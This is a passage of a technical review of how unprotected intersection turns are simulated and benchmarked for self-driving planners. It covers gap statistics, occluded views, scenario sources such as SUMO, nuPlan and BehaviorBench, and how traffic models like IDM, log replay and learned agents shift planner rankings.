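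Heavier traffic makes an empty road rare. Under the reading of the Challenge traffic more favorable to the rule, a new car arrives somewhere on the road each second with probability 0.7, so the chance that no car arrives over the next 3 seconds is 0.3 cubed, or 2.7%. On a road with one lane each way and a probability of 0.2 per lane, it is 26%. With a 5-second threshold, the figures are 0.2% and 11%. The calculation ignores how real traffic bunches, but it helps explain how a rule that succeeded in over 99% of the easier runs could fail in most of the Challenge runs.

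These problems are not inherent to written rules. An engineer could give each lane its own threshold, or compare when each car will arrive with when the ego car will be in its lane. In the study, a learned policy beat one simple rule that did neither. Isele and colleagues similarly offered their analysis as a guide to improving the rule.

### Hidden cars

In the main experiment both controllers know the position of every car. At many real intersections a building, a hedge or a parked van blocks the view, and the driver has to edge forward to see. For example, a sensor might be 3 m to the side of a building's corner, with traffic passing 5 m beyond the corner. The sensor covers only about 7 m of the lane on that side from 4 m behind the corner, 18 m from 1 m behind, and 78 m from 0.2 m behind, which is about 4 seconds of traffic at 20 m/s.

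In the 2018 study, some cars are hidden from the ego car, the time limit rises from 20 to 60 seconds, and the other cars never brake, even if the ego car pulls out too early. Isele and colleagues added a creeping movement to the rule so that the car could get a better view, and trained the creep-and-go network to choose when to edge forward.

The rule with creeping again had no collisions, but many of its runs timed out, even with three times as long to cross. The creep-and-go network collided in 3.7% to 7.1% of runs, depending on the scenario. The time-to-go network's highest collision rate in the main experiment was 0.84%.

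The second experiment blocked the view and also changed the other cars' behavior, so the results cannot show how much of the increase came from each. Some near misses in the main experiment may have avoided becoming crashes only because another car braked, and in the second experiment they would all be crashes. The study also reports no figures for the rule without creeping and does not describe how its creeping works, so a reader cannot tell how many of the timeouts come from the rule's caution and how many from the way it edges forward.

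A collision in one run out of every 14 to 27 is far too many for real use. The rule is safer, but its timeouts make it an unattractive choice too. The authors had already called the networks in the 2017 version unsuitable for real cars in their current form, even though those networks had much lower collision rates.

*Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, a later paper by Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), describes a method meant to provide the safety guarantee that learned policies lack. The method estimates the probability that a car will stay safe given what it can currently see, and limits the car's actions to keep that probability above a chosen level. The limit can be added to a learned policy or to a model predictive controller.

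Newer learned planners still have trouble with hidden road users. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) inserts hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into traffic recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo. In its hardest tests, a search through more than a thousand manoeuvres found no safe one that began after the hidden road user came into view. The manoeuvres it did find were safe only if the road user was seen earlier, so in these cases a controller has to slow down before the road user is visible.

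On the 31 hardest tests with hidden vehicles, the learned planner LatentDriver hit the vehicle 90.3% of the time, the rule-based PDM-Closed 69.4%, and a version of the IDM set to drive more slowly 11.1%. With the hidden vehicle removed, the slower IDM covered a median of 36.7 m in 4 seconds, compared with 63.7 m for LatentDriver.

Caution explains only part of LatentDriver's result, because the planner crashed just as often when the researchers made the obstacles transparent. Ma and colleagues suspect that it crops its input so tightly that it can leave out a vehicle in plain view. In tests where the car still had time to react, adding examples of safe manoeuvres to the ordinary driving data used for training cut LatentDriver's collision rate with hidden road users from 78.4% to 23.7%. It also made the planner drive more slowly, the same trade-off between safety and speed seen in the Honda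 study eight years earlier.

### Towards a real car

The Honda researchers then worked on the training itself. A policy that learns by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes, which is acceptable in SUMO but not on a street. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) used predictions of what other cars would do to restrict which actions the car could try while learning to turn at an intersection without a signal.

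They also tested the network on real traffic, without letting it drive. In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, Isele and Cosgun (2017) recorded about a minute of traffic, some 20 cars, at a T-junction in Mountain View, California, while a person in the car noted when a left turn would have been safe. A network trained in simulation and then on this recording exceeded 90% success on it with about half the training needed by a network without simulated experience.

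On a second recording from the same junction, success levelled off at about 80%. Isele and Cosgun blamed the small amount of data, which is very likely right, since the network had 20 cars to learn from. The recorded drivers also could not react to the ego car, so the test left out the braking that may have prevented some crashes in the simulator. When Isele and Cosgun put the network back into the simulated left turn, the car repeatedly waited until the time limit.

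## Building the intersection scenarios

The Honda rule crossed successfully more than 99% of the time at four simulated intersections and 39% of the time at the fifth, which had a wider road and denser traffic. Each design choice like these affects the success rate, the collision rate or the completion time.

### Road, start and goal

Building a scenario starts with the road layout. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env* defines the only intersection layout in highway-env, a small open-source driving simulator. Two roads with one lane each way cross at right angles, and one road has priority. By default the ego car arrives on the minor road and turns left, so it must yield to all other traffic. Each extra lane on the road it crosses adds about 3.5 m to its route, so the car takes longer to finish and spends more time in the path of other traffic. The car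 also needs a gap in one more stream of traffic, so timeouts increase too.

In highway-env, the ego car starts about 35 m before the intersection at 10 m/s, whereas in the 2018 study it started from a standstill. The simulator places a "challenger" car at about the same distance on a randomly chosen approach, driving straight ahead at 8 m/s. If neither car brakes, they reach the intersection within about a second of each other, so most runs contain a conflict by design. In roughly a quarter of runs, the simulator picks the ego car's own approach, and the code normally deletes the challenger for being too close, which makes those runs easier.

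The goal's position mainly affects completion time. On right turns in the 2018 study, the time-to-go network took 4.63 seconds and the rule took 6.46, a saving of 28%. If the goal had been 40 m farther away, both cars would have needed about 2 more seconds at the speed limit, and the saving would have been 22%. Completion times from benchmarks with different goal positions are therefore hard to compare, even as percentages.

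### How often a gap appears

The amount of traffic usually matters most. When a car enters each second with a fixed probability *p*, as in the 2018 study, the number of cars follows a binomial distribution, according to SUMO's *Randomness* page. The probability that no car enters in the next *k* seconds is (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.2, the chance of five empty seconds in a row is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With *p* = 0.7, the chance of even four is only 0.3^4, or about 0.8%. Because a controller can keep waiting, the average wait until such a gap begins is more useful. For a gap of *k* seconds, it is (1/(1 − *p*)^*k* − 1)/*p* − *k* seconds.

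| Arrival probability per second | Chance of 4 empty seconds | Average wait | Chance of 5 empty seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 41% | 3 s | 33% | 5 s |
| 0.4 | 13% | 13 s | 8% | 25 s |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 171 s | 0.2% | 581 s |

With a 20-second limit, a rule that goes only when the road will stay clear often times out in dense traffic. A five-second gap occurs within the limit in 92% of runs in the light traffic, while a four-second gap does so in about 10% of runs in the dense traffic. The rule's collision rate is zero in both cases because it never takes a short gap. Nearly all of its performance loss comes from timeouts, which the completion time leaves out.

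The timing of arrivals matters as well as the number of cars. SUMO also offers a Poisson process, in which the times between cars follow an exponential distribution. At an average of 0.7 cars per second, the chance of four seconds without a car is then about 6%, and the average wait falls from 171 seconds to 18, because cars bunch together and leave longer gaps between the bunches. At 0.2 cars per second the choice of model makes little difference. The chance of five seconds without a car is 37% with the Poisson process and 33% without it. Real traffic probably lies somewhere between the two models, because a Poisson process can put two cars a tenth of a second apart in the same lane and real drivers need more room than that.

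SUMO usually cannot insert cars into a lane in successive seconds, because they would be too close together, so the real flow at *p* = 0.7 may be well below the nominal one. When the simulation runs in steps shorter than a second, SUMO makes a new draw at every step, which brings the traffic closer to a Poisson process. The 2018 study used steps of 0.2 seconds, which may partly explain why its rule crossed in 39% of the dense runs, compared with 10% in the simple calculation.

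Gaps are much rarer across several lanes. If traffic in each lane is independent, the chance that all lanes are empty is the product of the separate chances. Six lanes with *p* = 0.2 each are all clear for five seconds with probability 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. With *p* = 0.7 in each of six lanes, a four-second gap has a probability of about 3 in ten trillion. The 0.7 in the Challenge scenario therefore probably did not apply to each lane, unless the road was still filling up when the runs began.

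A controller that times each lane separately needs a lane to be clear only while the ego car is in it. For a 5 m car crossing six lanes from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared, those times total 8.8 seconds. A rule with a single 5.1-second threshold requires all six lanes to be clear for the full 5.1 seconds, a total of 30.6 seconds. At *p* = 0.2 per lane, the first condition holds at about 14% of moments and the second at about 0.1%. Adding a margin of half a second before and after the car occupies each lane reduces the 14% to about 4%, still well above 0.1%.

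### Speeds, time limits and random seeds

Fast traffic is harder for a controller with a limited view because it has to detect cars from farther away. A car 5 seconds from the intersection is 100 m away at 20 m/s, but only 40 m away at 8 m/s, the average speed of new cars in highway-env. SUMO by default varies drivers' speeds with a standard deviation of 10%, so on a 20 m/s road about one car in six travels above 22 m/s. A car crosses the sequential network's 90 m view in 4.5 seconds at 20 m/s and 4.1 seconds at 22 m/s.

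highway-env's 13-second time limit favours controllers that push ahead. The ego car must travel about 80 m from its starting point, through the left turn, to a goal 25 m down the exit road. At its highest target speed of 9 m/s, this takes almost 9 seconds without stopping, which leaves about 4 for yielding, braking and getting back up to speed. A controller that lets two or three cars pass can easily time out.

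A longer time limit helps cautious controllers. In the dense single stream above, raising the limit from 20 to 60 seconds raises the chance of finding a four-second gap from 10% to 28%. The average completion time also rises because it now includes late crossings, even though the car drives exactly as before. A less careful controller's collision rate can rise too, since it attempts to cross in more of its runs.

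The random seed determines the traffic in each run. SUMO uses the same seed by default, so a user who leaves it unchanged can mistake 10,000 runs of one traffic pattern for 10,000 different trials. It is good practice to test both controllers with the same list of seeds, so that they face the same planned arrivals and chance accounts for less of the difference in their results. SUMO supports this by using separate random number generators for arrivals and driver behaviour.

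### Blocked views

The last choice is what the ego car can see. In the second experiment of the 2018 study, the ego car turned left across two lanes with obstacles 30, 60 or 90 m long beside the road. Isele and colleagues made three changes in this experiment: they blocked the view, doubled the traffic density and had the other cars never brake.

The time-to-go network, which cannot edge forward for a better view, collided in 29.2% of runs with the shortest obstacles, 36.7% with the middle ones and 27.9% with the longest. Its success rate fell from 70.7% to 57.2% to 26.3% as the obstacles got longer. The remaining runs timed out, and their share rose from 0.1% with the shortest obstacles to 46% with the longest, so the collision rate alone would make the longest obstacles look easiest. The creep-and-go network did slightly better with the longest obstacles than with the shortest (96.3% success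 against 92.8%), an odd result that the study does not explain.

### Hand-made and scripted scenarios

In SUMO and highway-env, the builder controls every one of these settings and can generate as many runs as computing time allows. This helps in finding out why a controller fails, because the builder can change one setting and keep the rest fixed. However, the scenarios have limited variety. The 2018 study has five layouts and highway-env has one, and neither includes pedestrians, cyclists or the irregular shapes of real intersections.

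CARLA is a more detailed simulator that renders camera images, so it can also test software that drives from raw sensor data. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides 220 test routes for CARLA, five for each of 44 scenario types. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one scripted scenario, and routes of the same type differ in town and weather.

The routes are short because CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for every offence. A car that covers 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44 if it runs two. On the older CARLA routes of 7 to 10 km, offences accumulated until every method scored below 10 out of 100, so the methods' scores differed little.

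Six of the 44 types are junction turns that Jia and colleagues class as merging, three with a signal and three without. Other types script an oncoming driver who takes priority or runs a red light. The six turns have 30 routes in total, so one route changes their combined success rate by 3.3 points and the rate for its own type by 20. The benchmark is meant to show which skills a driver lacks. It can detect large differences, but it has too few routes to rank two controllers that are both decent at left turns.

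*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) used the same 220 routes to test five learned planners that receive the exact positions of all objects instead of camera images. The best, PLUTO, succeeded on 35.9% of the routes. The paper also found that the shape of the map affects scores. In Bench2Drive, 22.3% of lanes are longer than 100 m, compared with 5.0% in nuPlan, where most of these planners were developed. Diffusion Planner, another of the five, represents each lane by a fixed number of points, so on a long lane few points fall near the car. In the same traffic, its driving score was 37.8 with whole lanes and 58.8 with lanes cropped to the area around the car.

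### Recorded scenarios

Recordings provide real roads and traffic for the scenarios. The nuPlan data come from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Karnchanachari and colleagues used database queries to search them for 73 types of situation, such as a car starting a left turn, and checked 100 examples of each type by hand.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built Val14, the most common test set, from up to 100 clips of each of 14 scenario types, for a total of 1,118 clips of 15 seconds each (*Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*). Only three of the types describe crossing an intersection: starting a left turn, starting a right turn and going straight through at traffic lights. At most 300 clips therefore carry one of these labels. A clip counts as a left turn whenever the human driver was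 moving and beginning to turn left across an intersection, even on a green arrow or with no oncoming traffic, so the number of unprotected turns is smaller still.

The mix of scenario types strongly affects the average score. Karnchanachari and colleagues broke down the results by type, with the other cars replaying their recorded movements. The rule-based planner, which uses the IDM, scored 73 overall, 81 when going straight through, 56 on left turns and 33 on right turns. UrbanDriver, a learned planner, scored 68 overall, 78 when going straight through, 48 on left turns and 14 on right turns. The rule-based planner's lead was largest on right turns. A test set made up only of turns would have given both planners much lower averages.

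Recordings also have gaps that a builder of hand-made scenarios would avoid. nuPlan excludes heavy rain and night driving because they would have made the automatic labelling worse. It has no direct record of the traffic lights, so software infers their state from how the cars move, and it was right 68.7% of the time in a hand-labelled sample. The simulation contains only the road users that the recording car could see. Dauner and colleagues point out that vehicles can therefore appear right in front of the ego car if it takes a different path. Some of the resulting collisions are due more to missing data than to driving mistakes.

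Most recorded driving is uneventful. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that a planner can do well on the Val14 benchmark by following its lane and checking for collisions. For their own benchmark, BehaviorBench, they pick harder cases from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds more than 570 hours of traffic from six US cities. They give each scene an interactivity score with six components, each of which is capped.

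| Component | Weight | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose recorded paths cross the ego car's path | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps of 0.1 s with time to collision under 3 s | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in the ego car's acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in its steering, weighted the same way | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| Road users within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

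The score is the weighted sum of the components, each divided by its cap. It is halved if the ego car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes. Suppose a recorded left turn has two crossing paths, 3 seconds of low time to collision, acceleration and steering each at half their caps, eight road users nearby and a goal 60 m away. Its score is 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.54. A straight crossing with the same values would score 0.27.

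Distelzweig and colleagues used the 1,000 highest-scoring scenes as their interactive set and drew another 1,000 at random for comparison. Because of the halving, no straight crossing can score above 0.5, so the set leans toward turns and lane changes and may leave out a dangerous crossing of a busy main road. The most heavily weighted component also scores two paths that cross several seconds apart the same as a near miss, although the time-to-collision component partly corrects for this.

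The choice of scenarios can change which planner scores higher. In traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 63.9 on the random set, compared with 58.1 for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. On the interactive set, PDM-Closed scored 24.1 and the learned policy scored 45.1.

BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, which is a serious omission for intersections. A left turn made on a green arrow in the recording may be unprotected in the simulation, because no red light stops the oncoming cars.

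### Rebuilt intersections

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replayed recorded traffic in CARLA. They rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in the simulator and selected 800 scenarios from 100 hours of video recorded by cameras mounted high above those intersections. In each scenario, they chose as the ego car one that stayed visible throughout. Because the cameras look down on the whole intersection, far fewer road users are missing than in recordings from a car. The equipment also logged the traffic signals, so nobody had to guess them. The other cars follow their recorded paths and do not react to the ego car.

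To find out how much the extra road users matter, Yu and colleagues deleted those that the ego car's cameras could not have seen and reran four learned planners. VAD's score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 out of 100, two other planners gained less than a point each, and the fourth got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that recordings with missing road users make the test easier. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because only one planner improved by more than a point.

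The 800 scenarios are split into 400 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. The published results are for the validation set, which Yu and colleagues divided into eight kinds of behaviour. Unprotected left turns are grouped with merging under "competing with other vehicles", while the "left turns" category contains ordinary left turns. Judging by VAD's percentages, the validation set has 36 scenarios in the competing category and 26 in the left-turn category, so one scenario changes the left-turn success rate by almost 4 points.

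The same arithmetic suggests that 25 runs are missing from the category breakdown for UniAD, the best planner. Its 65.2% success rate on left turns matches 15 out of 23 but no whole number out of 26. Across all eight categories its percentages imply 175 scenarios, while its overall rate of 47% matches 94 successes out of 200. The missing runs seem to count as failures in the total. If so, UniAD's lead over VAD on individual manoeuvres looks larger than it is.

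### Places and runs

| Source | Who decides the traffic | Distinct places | Runs for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO, 2018 study | The builder | 5 layouts | 10,000 per layout, more on request |
| highway-env | The builder | 1 layout | Unlimited |
| Bench2Drive | A script for each scenario type | Simulated towns | 220 |
| nuPlan Val14 | Recorded drivers | Four cities | 1,118 |
| BehaviorBench | Recorded starting positions, then a choice of traffic models | Six US cities | 1,000 interactive, 1,000 random |
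| DriveE2E | Recorded drivers | 15 intersections | 200 for validation, 200 for testing |

A large number in the last column cannot make up for a small one in the column before it, because ten thousand runs at one layout give a precise collision rate for that layout but very little information about other roads. Learned policies have a further advantage when the training and test sets share places. nuPlan puts all recordings from the same city and day in the same set, but the sets overlap geographically, so a planner may have trained on the intersection where it is tested. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four cities with replayed traffic. It scored 57 in Las Vegas, 49 in Boston, 39 in Pittsburgh and 23 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

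## How the other cars behave

Suppose the ego car pulls out of a side road in front of a car that is 2 seconds away. Whether they crash depends largely on the other car, which in a simulation is driven by software the researchers choose, called the traffic model. Three kinds are common: a car-following formula, a replay of recorded traffic and a learned model. In the 2018 study, the other car could brake in one experiment but not in the other.

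### The Intelligent Driver Model

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) calculates one number for each car at each time step, the car's acceleration. It needs the car's speed *v*, the distance *s* to the car ahead and the closing speed Δ*v* between the two:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*g*/*s*)²]

Here *g* is the gap the driver would like to have:

*g* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

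Distelzweig and colleagues use these settings in BehaviorBench, which they describe as similar to nuPlan's:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| *v*₀ | Desired speed | 15 m/s |
| δ | How late the car eases off as it nears the desired speed | 4 |
| *s*₀ | Minimum gap | 1 m |
| *T* | Desired time gap to the car ahead | 1.5 s |
| *b* | Braking rate | 3 m/s² |

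The 1 in the brackets stands for full acceleration on an empty road. The speed term grows as the car speeds up and cancels the 1 at the desired speed. The gap term grows as the gap to the car ahead shrinks relative to the desired gap, and the car brakes when the two terms add up to more than 1. The desired gap is the sum of the minimum gap, the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car.

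A car travelling at 10 m/s on the main road with nothing ahead has a speed term of (10/15)^4, or 0.198, so it accelerates at 0.80 m/s². If the ego car then turns into its lane 25 m ahead at 4 m/s, the closing speed is 6 m/s and the desired gap is 1 + 15 + 17.3 = 33.3 m. The gap term is (33.3/25)², or 1.776, and the acceleration becomes 1 − 0.198 − 1.776 = −0.97 m/s². After a step of 0.1 seconds, the car is travelling at 9.9 m/s and the simulator recalculates its acceleration.

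If the ego car turns in only 10 m ahead, the same formula gives braking of 10.3 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road. The braking rate *b* does not cap this value, because it enters the formula only through the desired gap. Unless the simulator adds a cap, an IDM car can brake hard enough to avoid a crash that the ego car's mistake would cause on a real street.

An IDM car does not react to the ego car until the ego car enters its lane. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that IDM cars ignore a car trying to merge from the next lane, then brake too hard when it merges anyway. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a junction where an IDM car follows the centre line of its lane straight into the ego car's path. One paper calls IDM traffic too passive and the other calls it uncooperative. Both descriptions fit, because an IDM car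 does not adjust to a car that is about to enter its lane, but it brakes for the ego car after almost any manoeuvre that puts the ego car in front of it. This favours a controller that enters without waiting for other cars to make room.

### Recorded traffic

In log replay, every other car repeats its recorded movements. If the ego car drives as the human did, the scene plays out almost exactly as it happened. If it pulls out where the human waited, the approaching car drives into it, and if it waits longer than the human did, the car behind may hit it.

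Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four learned planners through the same scenes twice, once with log replay and once with the other cars following their recorded paths but braking for obstacles. Of 656 paired runs, 195 ended in a collision that was not the ego car's fault under log replay, compared with 9 when the other cars could brake. Almost all of those 195 were rear-end collisions. The ranking of the four planners stayed the same, although adjacent planners were too close to separate.

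*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes a system that is trained with reactive traffic but tested on log replay, so that errors in the traffic model cannot affect the test result and other teams can reproduce it. This is a reasonable argument for using log replay to test short-term prediction. It is much weaker for a turn across traffic, where much of the difficulty lies in how the other driver reacts.

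Pedestrians and cyclists usually follow their recorded movements even when the other cars react to the ego car. Karnchanachari and colleagues chose this for nuPlan because these road users are often uncooperative and hard to model, and BehaviorBench does the same. In an unprotected left turn, the pedestrian on the far crosswalk therefore does not speed up or slow down in response to the ego car.

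### Learned traffic

SMART, a model trained on recorded traffic, predicts driving somewhat as a language model predicts text. It has a vocabulary of half-second movements and predicts the next one for every car in the scene. Hagedorn and colleagues put SMART into nuPlan and had it take the most probable movement each time, so that repeated runs give the same result. When the ego car pulls out, a SMART car does what human drivers most often did in similar surroundings. It can respond to a car in the next lane. In the simulations, SMART cars in turning lanes entered the intersection much sooner than IDM cars.

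SMART traffic also looks more like real traffic than IDM traffic does. On a realism score that compares simulated with recorded driving, Distelzweig and colleagues measured 0.74 for SMART and 0.67 for IDM on their interactive scenes. The recordings score 0.80.

Learned traffic can also come from self-play, in which a single policy drives every car during training and learns by reinforcement to drive among copies of itself. Self-play needs no human data, and the policy may settle on conventions that no human driver shares. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) staged 63 conflicts at intersections and roundabouts between a car on the main road and a car behind a stop line on the side road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the conflicts. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car yielded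 in only one conflict.

An ego car that pulls out in front of such traffic will usually avoid a collision, and the other cars may have yielded to let it in. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play training to bring the policy closer to human driving customs.

Researchers can also vary the driving style. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network under many reward settings and gave it the settings as an input, so they can choose a style after training. Their aggressive cars receive a tenth of the normal penalty for collisions. Their cautious cars lose reward above 10 m/s or when the time to collision with the car ahead falls below 8 seconds. In one scene, a cautious car stayed stopped at the entrance to an intersection for the whole clip, while the human driver in the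 recording went straight in. In another, a cautious car reversed to make room for an aggressive one turning across its path.

### Home advantage

Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that IDM traffic may give their IDM planner an "unfair advantage", because both follow nearly the same formula. The surrounding cars stay in their lanes, keep the distances the planner would keep, and never cut in. PDM-Closed, whose proposals also use the IDM, benefits similarly. It predicts that other cars will hold their speed for the next 4 seconds, which is reasonable for cars that only follow their lane.

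The nuPlan results are weak evidence that a planner benefits from sharing a formula with the simulated traffic. Switching from log replay to IDM traffic raised the IDM planner's score by 3 points and lowered UrbanDriver's by 1. But nuPlan's simplest planner, which drives in a straight line at constant speed and shares no formula with the traffic, gained 5. Some of the IDM planner's gain may come just from other cars braking instead of running into it.

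A planner can even score lower when the surrounding cars use the same formula. Hagedorn and colleagues found that when IDM cars surround an IDM planner, neither accounts for vehicles in adjacent lanes, and cars suddenly appear in front of each other. Replacing the IDM traffic with SMART raised the planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scene.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning can become much more dependent on the traffic it trains with. Over billions of steps it learns how those particular cars respond, including how late they will brake, and training does not reward it for learning anything else. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a self-play policy for 100 billion steps and tested it on their interactive scenes. It caused a collision in 0.5% of scenes when copies of itself drove the other cars, 4.0% with IDM traffic, 4.6% with SMART and 21.2% with log replay. More training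 did not close the gap between its own traffic and IDM.

They interpret this as overfitting, and I think they are mostly right, though the traffic explains part of it. The self-play cars are good at avoiding collisions with anyone. PDM-Closed, which did not train with them, also caused fewer collisions among them than in IDM traffic (0.9% against 1.7%). But its rate only roughly halved, while the self-play policy's fell to an eighth.

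Overfitting of this kind can be avoided. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the gains of NOMAD, a self-play method, held up with log replay and with partners from separate training runs. Log replay is the harder test, since the partners from other runs were trained by the same recipe. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started from a self-play policy trained on varied driving styles and found that most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which it kept yielding or got stuck. They went back to a point before each failure, let the policy retry in another style, and trained it on the retries that worked. The policy improved in all eight kinds of BehaviorBench traffic.

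### Eight kinds of traffic in BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench tests every planner on both its random and interactive sets with eight kinds of traffic: IDM, SMART, log replay, the self-play policy, the three driving styles and a mixture of those styles. A scene scores zero if the ego car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise the score depends on comfort and how well the car keeps to its lane. The table gives average scores out of 100. The learned policy is the self-play policy, with scores averaged over three training runs.

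| Traffic | Random: PDM-Closed | Random: learned policy | Interactive: PDM-Closed | Interactive: learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 63.9 | 58.1 | 24.1 | 45.1 |
| Self-play policy | 67.1 | 64.6 | 29.2 | 59.5 |
| SMART | 61.1 | 56.8 | 30.4 | 47.2 |
| Log replay | 56.9 | 53.4 | 20.7 | 37.1 |
| Aggressive | 55.4 | 58.0 | 20.8 | 46.5 |
| Normal | 53.6 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 42.6 |
| Cautious | 47.7 | 52.3 | 8.4 | 40.1 |
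| Mixed styles | 51.6 | 55.4 | 12.7 | 42.6 |

On the random scenes, the ranking depends on the traffic. PDM-Closed leads the learned policy by 5.8 points with IDM traffic and trails it by 2.6 with aggressive traffic. The reversal comes from PDM-Closed, which scores 8.5 points lower in aggressive traffic, while the learned policy's score barely changes. Some of the leads are small, and another draw of 1,000 scenes might reverse them.

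With IDM traffic on the random scenes, the learned policy reached its goal in 92.2% of scenes and PDM-Closed in 67.7%, with nearly equal rates of at-fault collisions (1.4% and 1.2%). PDM-Closed still had the higher overall score because it drives smoothly and keeps to its lane, while the learned policy jerks and wanders. Ranking the controllers only by how often they get across would put the learned policy first.

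In the interactive scenes, the learned policy leads in all eight kinds of traffic. PDM-Closed does worst among cautious cars, reaching its goal in only 8.7% of scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that cautious cars block its way and that it cannot change lanes or negotiate.

The learned policy reached more goals than PDM-Closed but caused more collisions, and the trade-off depended on the traffic. With IDM traffic, it reached 554 more goals in the 1,000 interactive scenes and caused 23 more collisions, or about 24 more goals for each extra collision. With log replay, it reached 425 more goals and caused 181 more collisions, or about 2 more goals for each extra collision. The planners and starting positions were the same in both comparisons.

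Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses PDM-Closed until all 15 of its proposals score zero, then switches to the learned policy. The hybrid did better than either PDM-Closed or the learned policy alone in every kind of traffic except cautious cars on the interactive scenes, where the learned policy alone did slightly better.

### Two replacements for IDM in nuPlan

Two studies from late 2025 replaced nuPlan's IDM cars with learned ones and came to different conclusions about which planners benefit. Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART to drive all of these cars and tested 13 planners and a replay of the human driver, which they count as a fourteenth. Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into trajectories. It drives only the cars most likely to interact with the ego car, and the rest replay their recorded trajectories.

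Both studies used Test14-hard, a set built from the scenes of each type on which PDM-Closed scored worst. For the planners below, the two studies' scores with IDM traffic agree to within about a point, which makes the other columns easy to compare.

| Driver | Kind | IDM traffic (Hagedorn) | SMART traffic | IDM traffic (Peng) | nuPlan-R traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human | Recording | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
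| IDM planner | Rule-based | 62 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 76 | 67 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 43 | 41 | 43 | 46 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |

In these studies, IDM traffic inflates rule-based planners' scores in hard scenes, but the results for learned planners differ. With SMART traffic, nearly every planner lost points. Planners trained by imitation lost the most on Val14, the standard set (5.2 points on average, against 2.0 for rule-based planners), and the least on Test14-hard (2.8 against 4.5). In nuPlan-R, most of the learned planners gained points, and PlanTF and Diffusion Planner overtook PDM-Closed on the hard scenes. With SMART traffic, no planner trained purely by imitation came within 10 points of PDM-Closed on either set. The learned planner that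 beat PDM-Closed was CaRL, which was trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop with IDM traffic and scored 82 on the hard scenes against 74.

Peng and colleagues conclude that their traffic finally shows the interactive skill of learned planners, but the first row of the table suggests another explanation. The replayed human lost 5 points with SMART and gained 17 in nuPlan-R. It follows the recorded path whatever happens, so it can score well only if the other cars also stay close to their recorded behavior.

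If nuPlan-R traffic stays close to the recording, it favours planners that learned to imitate recorded drivers. Its scores are similar to log-replay scores. On an ordinary test set in nuPlan-R, the replayed human scored 94, PlanTF 85 and Diffusion Planner 88. With log replay on Val14, the same three scored 94, 85 and 90 (Hagedorn et al.). The test sets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

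*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) argues that some scoring rules measure closeness to the human's recorded drive and so penalize planners that drive well in a different way. It suggests that this also partly explains the score shifts in both studies. The explanation fits the nuPlan-R results, where imitators gained, better than the Val14 results with SMART, where imitators lost the most.

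Learned traffic also makes mistakes. Peng and colleagues based their model on an earlier one, Nexus, and report that theirs collides with the ego car in 1.45% of cases, compared with 1.75% for Nexus. *AutoWorld* (2026), which presents a rival model, reports collision rates of 34.5% between Nexus traffic and a rule-based planner and 38.3% with a learned planner. The tests must differ in more than the choice of planner, but a twentyfold gap is a reason to check how a traffic model behaves around the planner under test.

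### Pushing the scenes to the edge

Hagedorn and colleagues also ran the planners on 30 lane changes from interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes edited to be harder, with ten each in light, medium and dense traffic. They report that rule-based planners got worse gradually as traffic thickened, while the performance of learned planners collapsed.

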